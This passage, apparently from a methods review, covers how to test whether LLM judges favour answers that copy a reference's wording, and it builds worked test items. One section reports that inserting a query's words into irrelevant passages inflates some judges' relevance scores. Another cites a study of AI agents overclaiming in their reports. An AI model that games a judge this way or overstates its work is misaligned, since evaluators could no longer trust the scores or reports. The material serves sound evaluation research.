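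The figures also do not settle how a judge might use shared words. A judge that looks for repeated strings should depend more on two-word sequences than on single words. This was true on SciEntsBank but not on Beetle.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) provides evidence that language-model judges do more than compare strings. When the original reference in the prompt was replaced with a different one, judges often rejected answers that matched the replacement. A judge that only compared strings would have accepted them, so these judges evidently also relied on their own knowledge of the question.

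In normal marking, knowing that two terms mean the same thing should help a judge accept a correct rewording. The gap between how often judges accept exact matches and how often they accept correct rewordings should therefore be widest for obscure facts, such as the alternative name of a minor chemical compound, and close to zero for "atomic bomb" and "nuclear weapon". Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

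In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to give several answers to an ambiguous question, one for each reading, and used a judge to check which predicted answers matched the accepted ones. When choosing the judge, they compared two versions of Qwen3, with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters. The accuracy of their judgements differed by only 1.4% on average, but the smaller model more often marked non-obvious reformulations as incorrect. Strict errors of this kind would produce a wording gap, but the comparison does not include the pass rate for copied answers, which is needed to calculate one.

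### A search query in place of the reference

Judges also rate how relevant a passage is to a search query, and they might reward a passage for repeating the query's words. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated the effect of those words from the effect of the query's meaning. They took passages that both people and the judge had rated irrelevant and added one sentence to the start of each. For the query "do goldfish grow", they used these sentences:

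| Inserted sentence | Answers the query? | Uses the query's words? |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that "these orange cyprinids" keep increasing in size | yes | no |
| A statement that "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping | no | yes |
| "do goldfish grow" | no | yes, in full |

Four open models, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, rated the relevance of passages from 0 to 3. When the inserted sentence answered the query in other words, most of the models raised their rating to 1 or 2 and rarely gave a 3. When it was the sentence about word grouping, Gemma rated passages about as high as the real answer, while Qwen mostly still gave a 0. When it was the query itself, Gemma gave most passages a 3, while Mistral and Qwen were relatively robust.

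Gemma thus rated passages higher for repeating the question than for answering it. It was too lenient toward the repeated question, which contains no information. Its modest ratings for the real answer may be fair, because one relevant sentence hardly makes an otherwise irrelevant passage perfectly relevant.

The experiment did not compare a sentence that answers the query in the query's own words, such as "Goldfish grow throughout their lives", with one that answers it in other words, so it did not measure a preference for copied wording. That comparison would also need a plainer rewording than "orange cyprinids". A small model might not know that goldfish belong to the carp family, and its low rating would then reflect a gap in its vocabulary.

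Yu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite whole passages and check that the meaning had not changed. Putting a passage into the active voice had almost the same effect on the ratings as putting it into the passive. The two versions share most of their words but order them differently, so word order seems to affect these judges' ratings less than the presence of the query's words. Summarising a passage consistently lowered its rating. Expanding a passage raised initially low ratings but could lower initially high ones. A rewording could therefore be rated lower than the copied answer because it is shorter.

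### Judges that tolerated paraphrase

The main evidence against a general preference for particular wording comes from researchers at the RAND Corporation. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that alters the answers in a data set and checks whether a judge's marks respond as they should. The researchers used it to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which are larger than the judges in most of the experiments above. GPT-4o mini wrote the altered answers and Gemini 3 Pro checked them.

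Three of the data sets include a paraphrase test. HarmBench and FORTRESS contain responses to harmful or dangerous requests, and the judges mostly mark these responses yes or no. PERSUADE contains school students' essays, which the judges mark from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected mark, averaged over all four.

| Data set | Paraphrased text | Changed spacing or indentation (three tests) | Identical text, marked repeatedly |
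|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 71.7% | 50.0–61.7% | 68.2% |
| FORTRESS | 57.5% | 72.5–82.5% | 83.3% |
| PERSUADE | 60.0% | 35.0–52.5% | 37.5% |

On HarmBench and PERSUADE, judges handled paraphrases better than extra blank lines. Dev and colleagues conclude that judges handled paraphrase more consistently than any other change, and report a lowest result of 40%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the essays. But their table of results by test shows a lowest paraphrase result of 50% for the essays and lists the 40% under FORTRESS, where judges did worse only on responses rewritten to deserve the opposite mark.

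The last column shows how much of this may be noise. Judges gave the expected mark to identical essays only 37.5% of the time, so their failures on paraphrased essays may have nothing to do with wording. The best evidence in these data that rewording can change a mark comes from FORTRESS, where repeated marks were much steadier and paraphrasing was followed by a drop of about 26 percentage points.

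However, each judge marked only about ten paraphrases per data set, so a result of 4 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 74%. The essays were also not pairs of equally good answers. GPT-4o mini may have improved the students' prose, in which case a higher mark could be deserved. Wrong marks for paraphrased essays were often far off. The average error for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.2 points over all the paraphrased essays. About half or more of these essays received exactly the expected mark, so the others must have been off by two points or more on average.

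The judges in this experiment followed a rubric and had no reference answer, so the experiment tests whether rewording an answer changes its mark. A judge could pass that test and still favour the reference's wording when the prompt includes a reference answer.

Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, give another reason for caution about the RAND software. They used its tests to rank 11 judges on how well they recognise whether a summary is faithful to its source. The ranking barely correlated with the judges' performance on human-labelled examples (a rank correlation of 0.100). Ludwick and Hsiao's own software, which designs new tests for each marking task, reached 0.852. They are promoting a rival tool, but the RAND correlation is so low that a good result on a generic paraphrase test should not count for much by itself.

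A judge can also tolerate paraphrases because it pays little attention to what they say. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured both sides of this. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The researchers edited the claims, sometimes changing only the style and sometimes the substance, and human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. Two numbers describe each judge:

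- S = the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not change it
- R = the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that should change it

On average S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered. The judges gave graded scores, and S was high partly because the researchers chose a cut-off between verdicts that kept S at 0.90 or above. With that cut-off, an ideal judge would still have an R close to 1.

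A judge that passes every answer has an S of 1, an R of 0 and no wording gap. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if the judge also rejects wrong answers that look right. The judges here were better at detecting when a claim had been broadened ("in this basin" becoming "in all basins") than when it had been made more certain (by dropping a word like "may"). When such a judge accepts a paraphrase, it may have missed a change in meaning.

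### A human text without the label "reference"

*Blind to the Human Touch* appears to show the opposite of exact-match preference. Nine judges with 1 to 12 billion parameters compared human and machine summaries of articles in more than 94,000 judgements. They seldom chose the human summary, and they favoured the machine summary more when it shared fewer words with the human one. If the human summary is the reference, these judges seem to prefer summaries that differ from it.

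The prompt gave the judge the article and two numbered summaries and asked for the better one. Nothing in it indicated that a person had written one of the summaries, or that researchers would later use that one as a standard, so the judge could not favour its wording on the grounds that it was the reference.

Overlap in this experiment measures how much the two candidates resemble each other, whereas a direct test would need to measure how much each resembles a third text. When two summaries are nearly identical, a judge has little basis for choosing between them, so any preference, whatever its origin, must weaken as overlap rises. The results fit this. Mistral 7B, for example, chose machine summaries in fewer than a quarter of cases once the overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1, was above 0.5. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and counted a choice only if the judge picked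 the same summary both times. When the summaries were similar, judges more often chose by position, picking the first or the last in both orders.

The researchers obtained these similar pairs by having two models rephrase the human summaries while keeping as many long phrases as possible. This material is close to what a direct test needs. A tester could check that a close rephrasing and a freer one were equally accurate, then put the human summary in the prompt as a labelled reference and have the judge score each rephrasing separately.

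The prompt included the source article, and a judge might favour sentences copied from it. Testing this would require measuring each summary's overlap with the article instead of with the other summary. If the human writers copied less from the articles than the models did, this preference could even explain why the judges chose the machine summaries. The opposite is equally possible, and the published comparison cannot distinguish the two.

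### Expectations by size of judge

The experiments suggest that a capable judge marking short factual answers will show a small average preference for exact matches, accepting most rewordings but occasionally rejecting an unfamiliar one. The preference should be stronger in small judges. In Saparina and Lapata's comparison, the smaller model was stricter about non-obvious rewordings. Its average disadvantage of 1.4% may understate the problem. If such rewordings made up a tenth of the answers and accounted for the whole difference, the small judge would be 14 percentage points worse on them.

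But size is only a rough guide. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the largest judge, Qwen3 8B, was among the least affected by the query's words, and Gemma 3 4B was the most affected. Yet when the only choices were "relevant" and "not relevant", the smaller Llama 3.2 3B rated passages too highly about half as often as Gemma did. Cong and colleagues found that the ranking of models also depends on the questions. On the hardest-to-mark fifth of SciEntsBank answers, Gemma 3 12B was right 16.6% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 2.1%. On Beetle, OpenChat-3.5 held up best on difficult answers, while Gemma's accuracy fell sharply.

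None of these studies compares judges of different sizes on matched pairs of copied and reworded answers. There is hardly any relevant evidence on the strongest judges. The RAND experiment used models from 2024 and 2025, so extending its results to models of late 2026 would be a guess, though better knowledge of synonyms would probably narrow the gap.

### Expectations by marking scale

Finer scales make judges less consistent. When Deng and colleagues went from two labels to five, the judge's accuracy fell from 76% to 57%. Some of that drop is automatic, because more labels give a judge more ways to be wrong. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34.

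*JudgeSense* (2026) found a similar difference after rewording the judge's instructions instead of the answers. Rewording reduced agreement by 0.181 on the task with an ordered scale, compared with 0.057 on the next most affected task. Both figures exclude the judges' disagreement with themselves on identical prompts. This suggests that small differences in wording are more likely to affect a graded mark than other kinds of judgment, although the experiment changed only the wording of the prompt.

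The relevance ratings collected by Yu and colleagues complicate these findings. The table shows how often each judge rated a passage in their 2019 test set above its human rating.

| Judge | Two labels | Four labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.8% | 49.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.5% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.6% | 47.0% |

All four judges overrated passages more often with four labels than with two. But when the researchers converted the four labels into "relevant" and "not relevant", the judges overrated fewer passages than when they had chosen between two labels. Many of the extra errors with four labels were therefore between neighbouring grades, such as "highly relevant" and "perfectly relevant", and they disappear if it only matters whether a passage counts as relevant.

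Cong and colleagues found that when answers were difficult to mark, judges more often chose the label "partially correct, incomplete", even for fully correct answers. A judge unsure about a rewording would probably do the same, which suggests that exact-match preference will lead to more frequent but smaller deductions on a graded scale.

The average gap in scores between exact copies and correct rewordings could be larger under either graded or binary marking. Suppose a graded judge gives half marks to 10% of correct rewordings and full marks to the rest and to all the copies. The gap is then 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a binary judge rejects 4% of the same rewordings and accepts everything else, the gap is 0.04. If it rejects 8%, the gap is 0.08. Binary marking may therefore not reduce the gap, even if it makes judges more consistent.

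### Expectations by length of answer

Rewording an answer of one or two words can remove all its overlap with the reference, but the judge has only one equivalence to check and can often match the synonym. The gap is therefore probably close to zero for common names and abbreviations, though the judge is likely to reject some obscure ones outright. For answers about a sentence long, the paraphrase result from Deng and colleagues suggests that the gap is small for a large judge. Length itself seems to matter little within this range, since word count had almost no correlation with how hard an answer was to mark in the data from Cong and colleagues.

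*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how changes in style affect the marks that a Llama and a Qwen model give to answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing. In a mathematics answer, "subtract 5 from both sides" might become "u gotta take away 5". Such changes hardly affected the marks in mathematics and programming but strongly affected those for essays.

The mathematics result is weaker than it sounds, because both models gave nearly full marks to most answers. Their marks had no meaningful correlation with human marks (0.00 for Llama and −0.04 for Qwen), so the marks may have been stable because the models hardly distinguished between good and bad answers. In programming, the correlation was about 0.48, which makes the stability there more convincing.

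The essay result does not isolate the effect of length either. Essays are longer than solutions to equations, but they also have no single right answer, and a marker may have good reason to mark down slang in them. The RAND essays are confounded in the same way, and also by their six-point scale. A judge comparing a long factual answer with a long reference might behave more like a marker of short answers, particularly if it checks one fact at a time.

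For long answers, it is uncertain whether a judge will score an exact copy of the reference above or below a rewording, because a bias toward model-like prose may outweigh any bias toward the reference's phrases. A difference in length between the two may also affect the score.

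## Writing pairs of answers that differ only in wording

It is hard to write two equally correct answers, one copied and one reworded, because most edits to a sentence change its meaning (*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, 2017). A tester therefore has to control what changes between versions and then have other people check the result.

### Choosing questions

The answer must allow at least two wordings with the same meaning. That excludes quotations, statutory definitions and technical terms without a true synonym. It also helps if a single word or number decides whether the answer is right, because the tester will later change it to make a wrong answer.

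Answers of one or two words are the easiest to check, but there are few ways to reword them. "EPA", for example, can become "Environmental Protection Agency" but little else. A sentence of about ten words allows the whole series below, though each extra word is another one that can accidentally change the meaning when reworded. If the judge normally marks one kind of answer, the test should use that kind.

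Public benchmarks supply references that someone else wrote, which keeps the tester from picking convenient wordings. But those references may have been in the judge's training data, a concern Yu and colleagues raise about the passages in their own relevance experiment. Writing new questions avoids this problem but takes more work.

### One question in five wordings

A graded series of answers can show which change lowered the mark, while a test with only a verbatim copy and a complete rewording can only reveal a gap. The table gives a graded series for the question "How long does light from the Sun take to reach Earth?" The last column is the Jaccard overlap with the reference, which is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

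| Version | Answer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Light from the Sun takes about 500 seconds to reach Earth. | 1.00 |
| Reordered | To reach Earth, light from the Sun takes about 500 seconds. | 1.00 |
| Synonyms | Light from the Sun needs roughly 500 seconds to reach Earth. | 0.69 |
| Changed units | Light from the Sun takes about 8.3 minutes to reach Earth. | 0.69 |
| Full rewording | Roughly 500 seconds go by before sunlight arrives at our planet. | 0.10 |

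If the judge gives the reordered version a lower mark even though it keeps every word, that suggests string matching. The version with synonyms and the version with changed units overlap equally with the reference answer, so if the judge marks down only the one with changed units, it is having trouble with the conversion rather than with unfamiliar words.

Changing units or notation needs a rule about rounding. For example, 8.3 minutes is 498 seconds, which is close enough for an answer that says "about", but "about 8 minutes" would be 480 seconds and lose detail. The judge's prompt should also state the rule. A grader prompt in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) accepts equivalent algebraic expressions, other names for a compound, converted units, and numbers that agree after rounding, such as 6.69 and 6.7. Some changes of notation need no rounding. *FactCorrector*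 (2026) gives its judge the pair "10 AM" and "10 in the morning" as an example of equivalence.

### Holding everything else constant

All five answers have eleven words, because the judges in Yu and colleagues' experiment rated shortened passages lower.

Both answers in a pair also need to be equally precise, down to words like "about". Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, had a model rewrite scientific claims and then asked 11 other models whether a table or figure supported them. Rewriting for a cautious tone turned "46.6% of participants" into "approximately 46.6% of participants", although the number was exact. Cautious rewriting raised the probability of a "supported" verdict in all 11 models, by 0.02 to 0.06 for claims the evidence supported and by 0.02 to 0.09 for claims it refuted. A hedge in only one answer could create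 or hide a gap in a test of wording.

Tone and grammar are harder to measure, so the writer has to read the versions side by side. In the table, "go by" and "our planet" are slightly more conversational than the reference. A strict tester might use "pass" instead of "go by", even though that makes the answer one word shorter.

### Who should write the rewordings

People write the most natural rewordings, but they tend to change too little. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, asked linguists to paraphrase German reference translations. After a first trial with 100 sentences produced only minor changes, the researchers asked for as much change as possible. They told the linguists to note the key concepts, write their own version without looking at the original, then compare the two and change any phrases that were still too similar.

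The bolder paraphrases received lower ratings for accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 100, one set of references fell from 85.3 to 81.8 and another from 86.7 to 80.8. Freitag and colleagues suspect that part of the drop comes from the rating method, since a translation that follows the source's word order is easier to rate. When they kept the better-rated of two paraphrases for each sentence, the average rose to 89.1. Some of that rise comes from the selection itself, because the higher of two noisy ratings tends to be too high. Commissioning two paraphrases and keeping the better one is still a sensible use of money, provided that new raters check the one chosen.

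Language models can write paraphrases much more cheaply than people can. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 benchmark questions. Most of the models they tested did worse on the paraphrases than on the originals. Average accuracy was the same, 0.54, on the first and fifth paraphrases, which the researchers cite as evidence that the paraphrases were sound. But it would also be the same if both had lost the same detail, so flawed paraphrases may explain part of the drop. The researchers say manual checks are still needed.

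Models can change the meaning of a text when rewording it, even when told not to. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, had Gemma 4 31B reword passages with an instruction to keep every claim and qualification. A review of 24 of the reworded passages found a possible unintended change of meaning in 20. The passages were 47 to 262 words long, so the rate is probably lower for single sentences.

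Model-written rewordings also have a recognisable style. A judge that favours predictable text may give them extra marks, which would hide a preference for the reference's wording. To reduce this risk, the tester can choose a model from a different developer than the judge's and have it write both wordings, including the one used as the reference.

Automatic synonym substitution takes the least effort of any method but gives the worst results. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two programs that swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its output. People rated their agreement that the meaning had been preserved on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree", and the programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70. One program turned a film review's "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The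 substitutions also introduced grammatical errors into 38% of the altered texts. When the researchers imposed stricter rules on meaning and grammar, the share of texts on which a program could fool the classifier fell from over 80% to under 20%, which shows that most of the classifiers' apparent weakness had come from bad substitutions.

These programs keep the swaps that confuse a classifier, so a program not designed to do that might damage the meaning of answers less. But the substitutions on SciEntsBank described earlier also damaged the meaning of answers, so a tester who uses this method has to read every result.

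### Wrong answers in both wordings

The test also needs wrong answers, because a judge that passes everything has no wording gap. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) describes a deployed guard that was supposed to detect when a rewrite changed an instruction's meaning. The guard approved all 15 faithful rewrites, so a test with only those would have given it a perfect score. It also approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug".

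Each question should have two wrong answers that make the same false claim. For the question about sunlight, changing "seconds" to "minutes" gives both:

| Version | Answer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong near-copy | Light from the Sun takes about 500 minutes to reach Earth. | 0.83 |
| Wrong, in fresh words | Roughly 500 minutes go by before sunlight arrives at our planet. | 0.05 |

The near-copy shares more words with the reference than the correct answer with synonyms does. These two, together with the correct answers, distinguish four kinds of judge that a smaller test would not.

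| Judge | Correct copy | Correct rewording | Wrong near-copy | Wrong, fresh words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by meaning | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Passes everything | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Counts shared words | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Accepts only exact matches | pass | fail | fail | fail |

A judge that accepts every answer gets the same score as one that compares meaning if the test contains only the two correct answers, one copied from the reference and one reworded. If the test contains only the copied answer and a wrong answer in different words, a judge that just counts words shared with the reference gets a perfect score.

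Leaving out the wrong two combinations of meaning and wording can reverse a test's result. Frias tested embedding metrics on pairs of texts with the same or opposite meanings. People naturally reverse a text's meaning by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing nearly every word. In Frias's material, natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. When the test contained only these two kinds of pair, the metrics almost always scored the reversals as closer in meaning than the restatements, and 13 of 18 results were exactly zero on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After Frias added reversals in distant wording and restatements in close wording, the results ranged from 0.440 to 0.815.

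The change that makes an answer wrong should be obvious, such as replacing "boils" with "freezes", another of *FactCorrector*'s examples. Replacing "about" with "exactly" may be too subtle, because some markers would forgive it. If subtle errors matter in practice, the tester can put them in a separate set.

A model can draft the wrong answers, but people need to review them. One test in the RAND software described earlier rewrites a response so that it deserves the opposite mark but keeps its topic and structure. Reviewers can accept, edit or reject each result. Dev and colleagues accepted the short responses without edits, but they had to edit 14 of the 16 records of AI agents' actions that the software had made worse.

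### Using each wording as the reference

So far the first wording has always been the reference, but judges may also prefer it for other reasons. In the example it repeats much of the question ("light from the Sun", "reach Earth"), which some judges reward. It may also be the more common phrasing. The crossed design therefore runs every item twice, once with each wording as the reference. In what follows, A is the verbatim version and B is the full rewording.

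| | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong answer in A's words | Wrong answer in B's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is the reference | copied | reworded | near-copy | fresh words |
| B is the reference | reworded | copied | fresh words | near-copy |

Suppose a judge marks out of 100 and gives A three extra points because it sounds familiar, plus two extra points to whichever answer matches the reference. With A as the reference, the copied answer leads by five points. With B as the reference, B gains two points for matching but A gains three for familiarity, so the copied answer trails by one. The average of 5 and −1 is 2, which is the advantage from matching. Testing with only A as the reference would have given 5.

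The calculation assumes that familiarity adds the same amount to A's mark in both halves. If marks are capped and both answers are already near the top, the cap cuts off some of the advantage and the cancellation is incomplete.

Swapping which answer is the reference doesn't cancel a difference in precision. Suppose A gives "about 8.3 minutes" and B gives "about 8 minutes". With B as the reference, A contains everything required and passes. With A as the reference, B lacks a detail and may fail, perhaps rightly. An exact copy of the reference passes both times, so if B fails, the average gap between the copy and the other answer is positive even if the judge has no preference for wording.

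Crossing all five versions would take 25 judgments of correct answers per question. Crossing each of the four rewordings only with the original takes 13, which is enough to answer most of the same research questions.

The most similar published design is in *Judging Against the Reference*, which pairs each of two references with each of two answers, so the right verdict is known for all four combinations. One of those references is false. When the false reference was a random one, its conflict with the judge's own knowledge cut GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of science questions from 98.5% to 49.8%. Using references that differ only in wording avoids that conflict because both are true.

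### Checking that the answers are equivalent

Before the pairs go to any judge, raters who didn't write them should decide whether both answers in each pair are correct. The raters should see the question, a reliable source for the facts, and the answers in random order, with no sign of which one is the reference. Otherwise they might mark down a rewording because it doesn't match the reference, which is the bias under study. The same batch should include the wrong answers, to confirm that they are wrong and to check that the raters are paying attention.

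Morris and colleagues advise asking raters whether a change preserves the meaning rather than whether two texts are "similar", since people may call two sentences similar when they differ by one crucial word. Raters also need a separate question about correctness. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), three annotators checked benchmark items rewritten in other formats and found that 97.83% of the rewrites kept the meaning but only 91.67% kept the intended answer. For a test of wording, raters should also say whether either answer contains anything the other lacks.

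One rater is too few to judge whether a rewritten answer keeps its meaning. Four researchers checked 282 of the rewritten claims in Wu and colleagues' study. They judged 81.8% of them consistent with the original, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.25. Kappa was low partly because it discounts chance agreement, and two people who each approved 81.8% of claims at random would agree about 70% of the time. A measure less sensitive to this gave 0.71. Even so, Wu and colleagues conclude that the raters disagreed about which claims had changed in meaning. With three raters, the tester can drop every pair that any of them disputes.

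Dropping disputed pairs may make the measured gap smaller than the judge's gap in ordinary use, because those pairs are probably also the ones a judge would find hardest. The tester should report how many pairs they dropped, and can run those pairs separately.

Models used as checkers miss changes of meaning in reworded text, which is the kind of text this test requires. Kaliutau changed one word in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always", and asked four models whether the meaning was intact. Kaliutau then made a second version by rewording the rest of each passage and leaving the sentence with the changed word as it was. A third run used the second version but gave the models a checklist that covered facts, negation, certainty, frequency, scope and causes. The table shows how often each model wrongly approved the passages.

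| Checker | One word altered | Rest reworded too | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

DeepSeek identified the error in one reworded passage, calling it a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", but approved the passage anyway. The checklist evidently helps, but Kaliutau did not include any faithful full rewordings, so it is unknown how many of those a model using the checklist would reject. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages that differed from the original only in a heading. A model with a checklist can therefore screen drafts, but people should make the final decision.

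### Measuring meaning and wording separately

A good rewording keeps the reference's meaning but changes its wording, and these need separate measures. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each set of judging instructions. The average similarity of the versions' embeddings was 0.93, which suggests that they meant much the same. Their average Jaccard overlap was 0.38, which shows that they shared well under half of their words.

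The 0.93 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reversal from "withhold" to "administer" in Frias's material scored 0.96. The two studies used different embedding models, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the problem is general. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences had a similarity of 0.96, and inserting "not" into one raised it to 0.98. Embedding similarity can find rewordings that change the subject, but it can't rule out a change in one decisive word.

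Subasic and colleagues also asked three annotators whether each pair of instructions required the same task. The annotators agreed well with one another (kappa = 0.78), but their average rating was 76 out of 100, short of full equivalence. That may be acceptable for instructions, though it would be too low for answers that are supposed to earn the same mark.

Word overlap is a sound measure of how much the wording differs, and a tester should calculate it for every answer, including the wrong ones. In Frias's first hand-written set, pairs meant to share one level of overlap averaged 0.721 when they had the same meaning and 0.520 when they had opposite meanings. Frias then built a new set by matching overlap item by item, without using an embedding model.

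### When the judge works from a source text

If the judge checks answers against a document, the copied answer quotes a passage and the reworded answer restates it. Ordinary answers don't work for this comparison because quotations are more often right, so a fair judge would give them higher marks. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words lie in verbatim runs of five or more words from the source. In one collection of model answers, people labeling the sentences found that the source did not support 12.2% of those the models had written themselves, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones.

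The tester therefore has to write the pair. Suppose the passage reads, "The Sun is about 150 million kilometres away. Light from the Sun takes about 500 seconds to reach Earth." The copied answer is the second sentence, and the reworded answer is version B from the series above. The crossed design adds a second passage, identical except that version B replaces the second sentence. The copied sentence should make sense on its own, because one that begins with "It" may lose its meaning outside the passage.

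The rule about verbatim runs gives different results from word overlap. It counts the reordered answer as copied because eight of that answer's eleven words form one run. It doesn't count the answer with synonyms as copied, even though the overlap is 0.69, because the only run of five or more words covers five of that answer's eleven words. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their test treats close paraphrases as a model's own writing. Recording both measures lets the tester see whether the judge responds to long quotations or to shared vocabulary.

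With a source text, a wrong answer can also be a true sentence copied from the passage that doesn't answer the question, such as "The Sun is about 150 million kilometres away" in this example. A judge that checks only whether the passage supports the answer will pass it, so the instructions must also require the answer to address the question. They should give equal credit for quoting and restating. Pham and colleagues wrote their own rubric for comparing answers so that it favoured neither copied text nor padding, and finalised it before any judge was given the answers from their trained models.

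## Running the judge and measuring the gap

Once the pairs of answers are ready, the tester has the judge score them and calculates how much higher the copies score. The result depends on the judge, the prompt and the number of questions, so the tester should choose all three before seeing any verdicts.

### Settings to fix before the run

A tester who changes the prompt or drops awkward items after seeing the results can make a gap appear or disappear. A dated plan prevents this if it specifies the judge's exact version, the full prompt, every setting, the rule for unreadable replies, the main measure and the number of pairs. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed such a plan before 12 judges marked school essays, and reported two failed predictions as prominently as the successful ones.

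Providers often let users request a model by a name that can later point to a different version. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used a marking model called Jev, requested under a "latest" name, and did not log which version answered in the main runs. A separate check on the same day as the main runs logged a single version for all 2,250 requests, so a switch is unlikely.

A new version of a judge can change scores a lot. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the essay scores in Sunkavalli's audit by 133 points out of 1,000. To catch unannounced changes, Sunkavalli had every judge re-mark the same 12 essays at the start, partway through and at the end. If a judge becomes stricter with all answers, the gap between copies and rewordings stays roughly the same as long as the two are run together. If all the copies ran first, the change would look like a preference for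 copying, so the tester should send the answers in random order.

The main run should use the judge's normal prompt. In *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026), a test of question answering over long documents, the judge's prompt accepts "minor paraphrase" and does not mention major ones. A judge that rejected a complete rewording under this prompt might be following its instructions. Repeating the run with a second prompt that has the same meaning shows how much the gap depends on the prompt's wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two judges compared answers under two equivalent prompts, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

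Researchers disagree about temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's output. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend testing judges at temperature 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under study. Suppose a judge at its usual temperature accepts a copy 90% of the time and a reworded version 60% of the time. At temperature 0 it would normally give the more likely verdict every time, so it would accept both and show no gap. A wording test should therefore use the judge's usual temperature.

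### Single marks and comparisons

Pass rates from single marking are the relevant measure wherever the judge normally marks answers one at a time, but they can miss a slight preference when both answers pass. Some providers report the probability a model gave each possible next word, and Miller recommends using these probabilities when the model answers without reasoning first. They could show that the judge was less sure of one answer than the other even though it accepted both.

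For comparisons, the prompt should include the reference and allow ties. The tester runs each pair in both orders, because many judges favour an answer for its position. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise record a tie. Suppose that in 400 pairs, the copy wins 90 times, the rewording wins 50 times and the other 260 are ties. The preference gap is (90 − 50) ÷ 400, or 10 percentage points. It helps to count declared ties separately from pairs where the judge's choice changed with the order, because those changes suggest position bias.

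Asking a judge to compare two answers can reveal a preference too small to change a mark, but it doesn't show whether either answer would have passed, and it can make a trivial difference look decisive. Yagubyan's two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared 29 pairs of good answers and also marked each answer separately. The average marks within a pair differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale, yet the judges often picked a winner when comparing the answers.

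Comparing two answers and marking each one separately give the most different results when the answers are close. In data from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's comparisons agreed with its single marks 97% of the time when ties were excluded, but only 70% when they were included. Two equally correct answers should tie, so the two modes will probably give different gaps, and a tester should report both.

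### Repeating identical calls

Some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same. To measure this noise, the tester sends the same calls several times with caching off, since a cache would return the stored reply.

Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times. At the default temperature, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same pair. At temperature 0, this fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. In the main experiment, the order of the answers varied at random between calls, so position bias may account for some of the differences.

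A newer judge was more consistent on a different task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 reports by AI agents eight times each from identical input. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reports, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Judges were much less consistent in *Rating Roulette* (2025), which measured how well they agreed with themselves over three runs on chatbot answers. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Llama 3.1 scored 0.265 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.507.

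Noise seems to be concentrated in borderline cases. Over five passes, Jev changed its verdict on about 3% of one set of chemistry answers. It gave each of the answers it changed its mind on a probability of passing between 0.4 and 0.6. Rewordings are more likely than copies to fall in that range, so a tester should measure noise separately for each.

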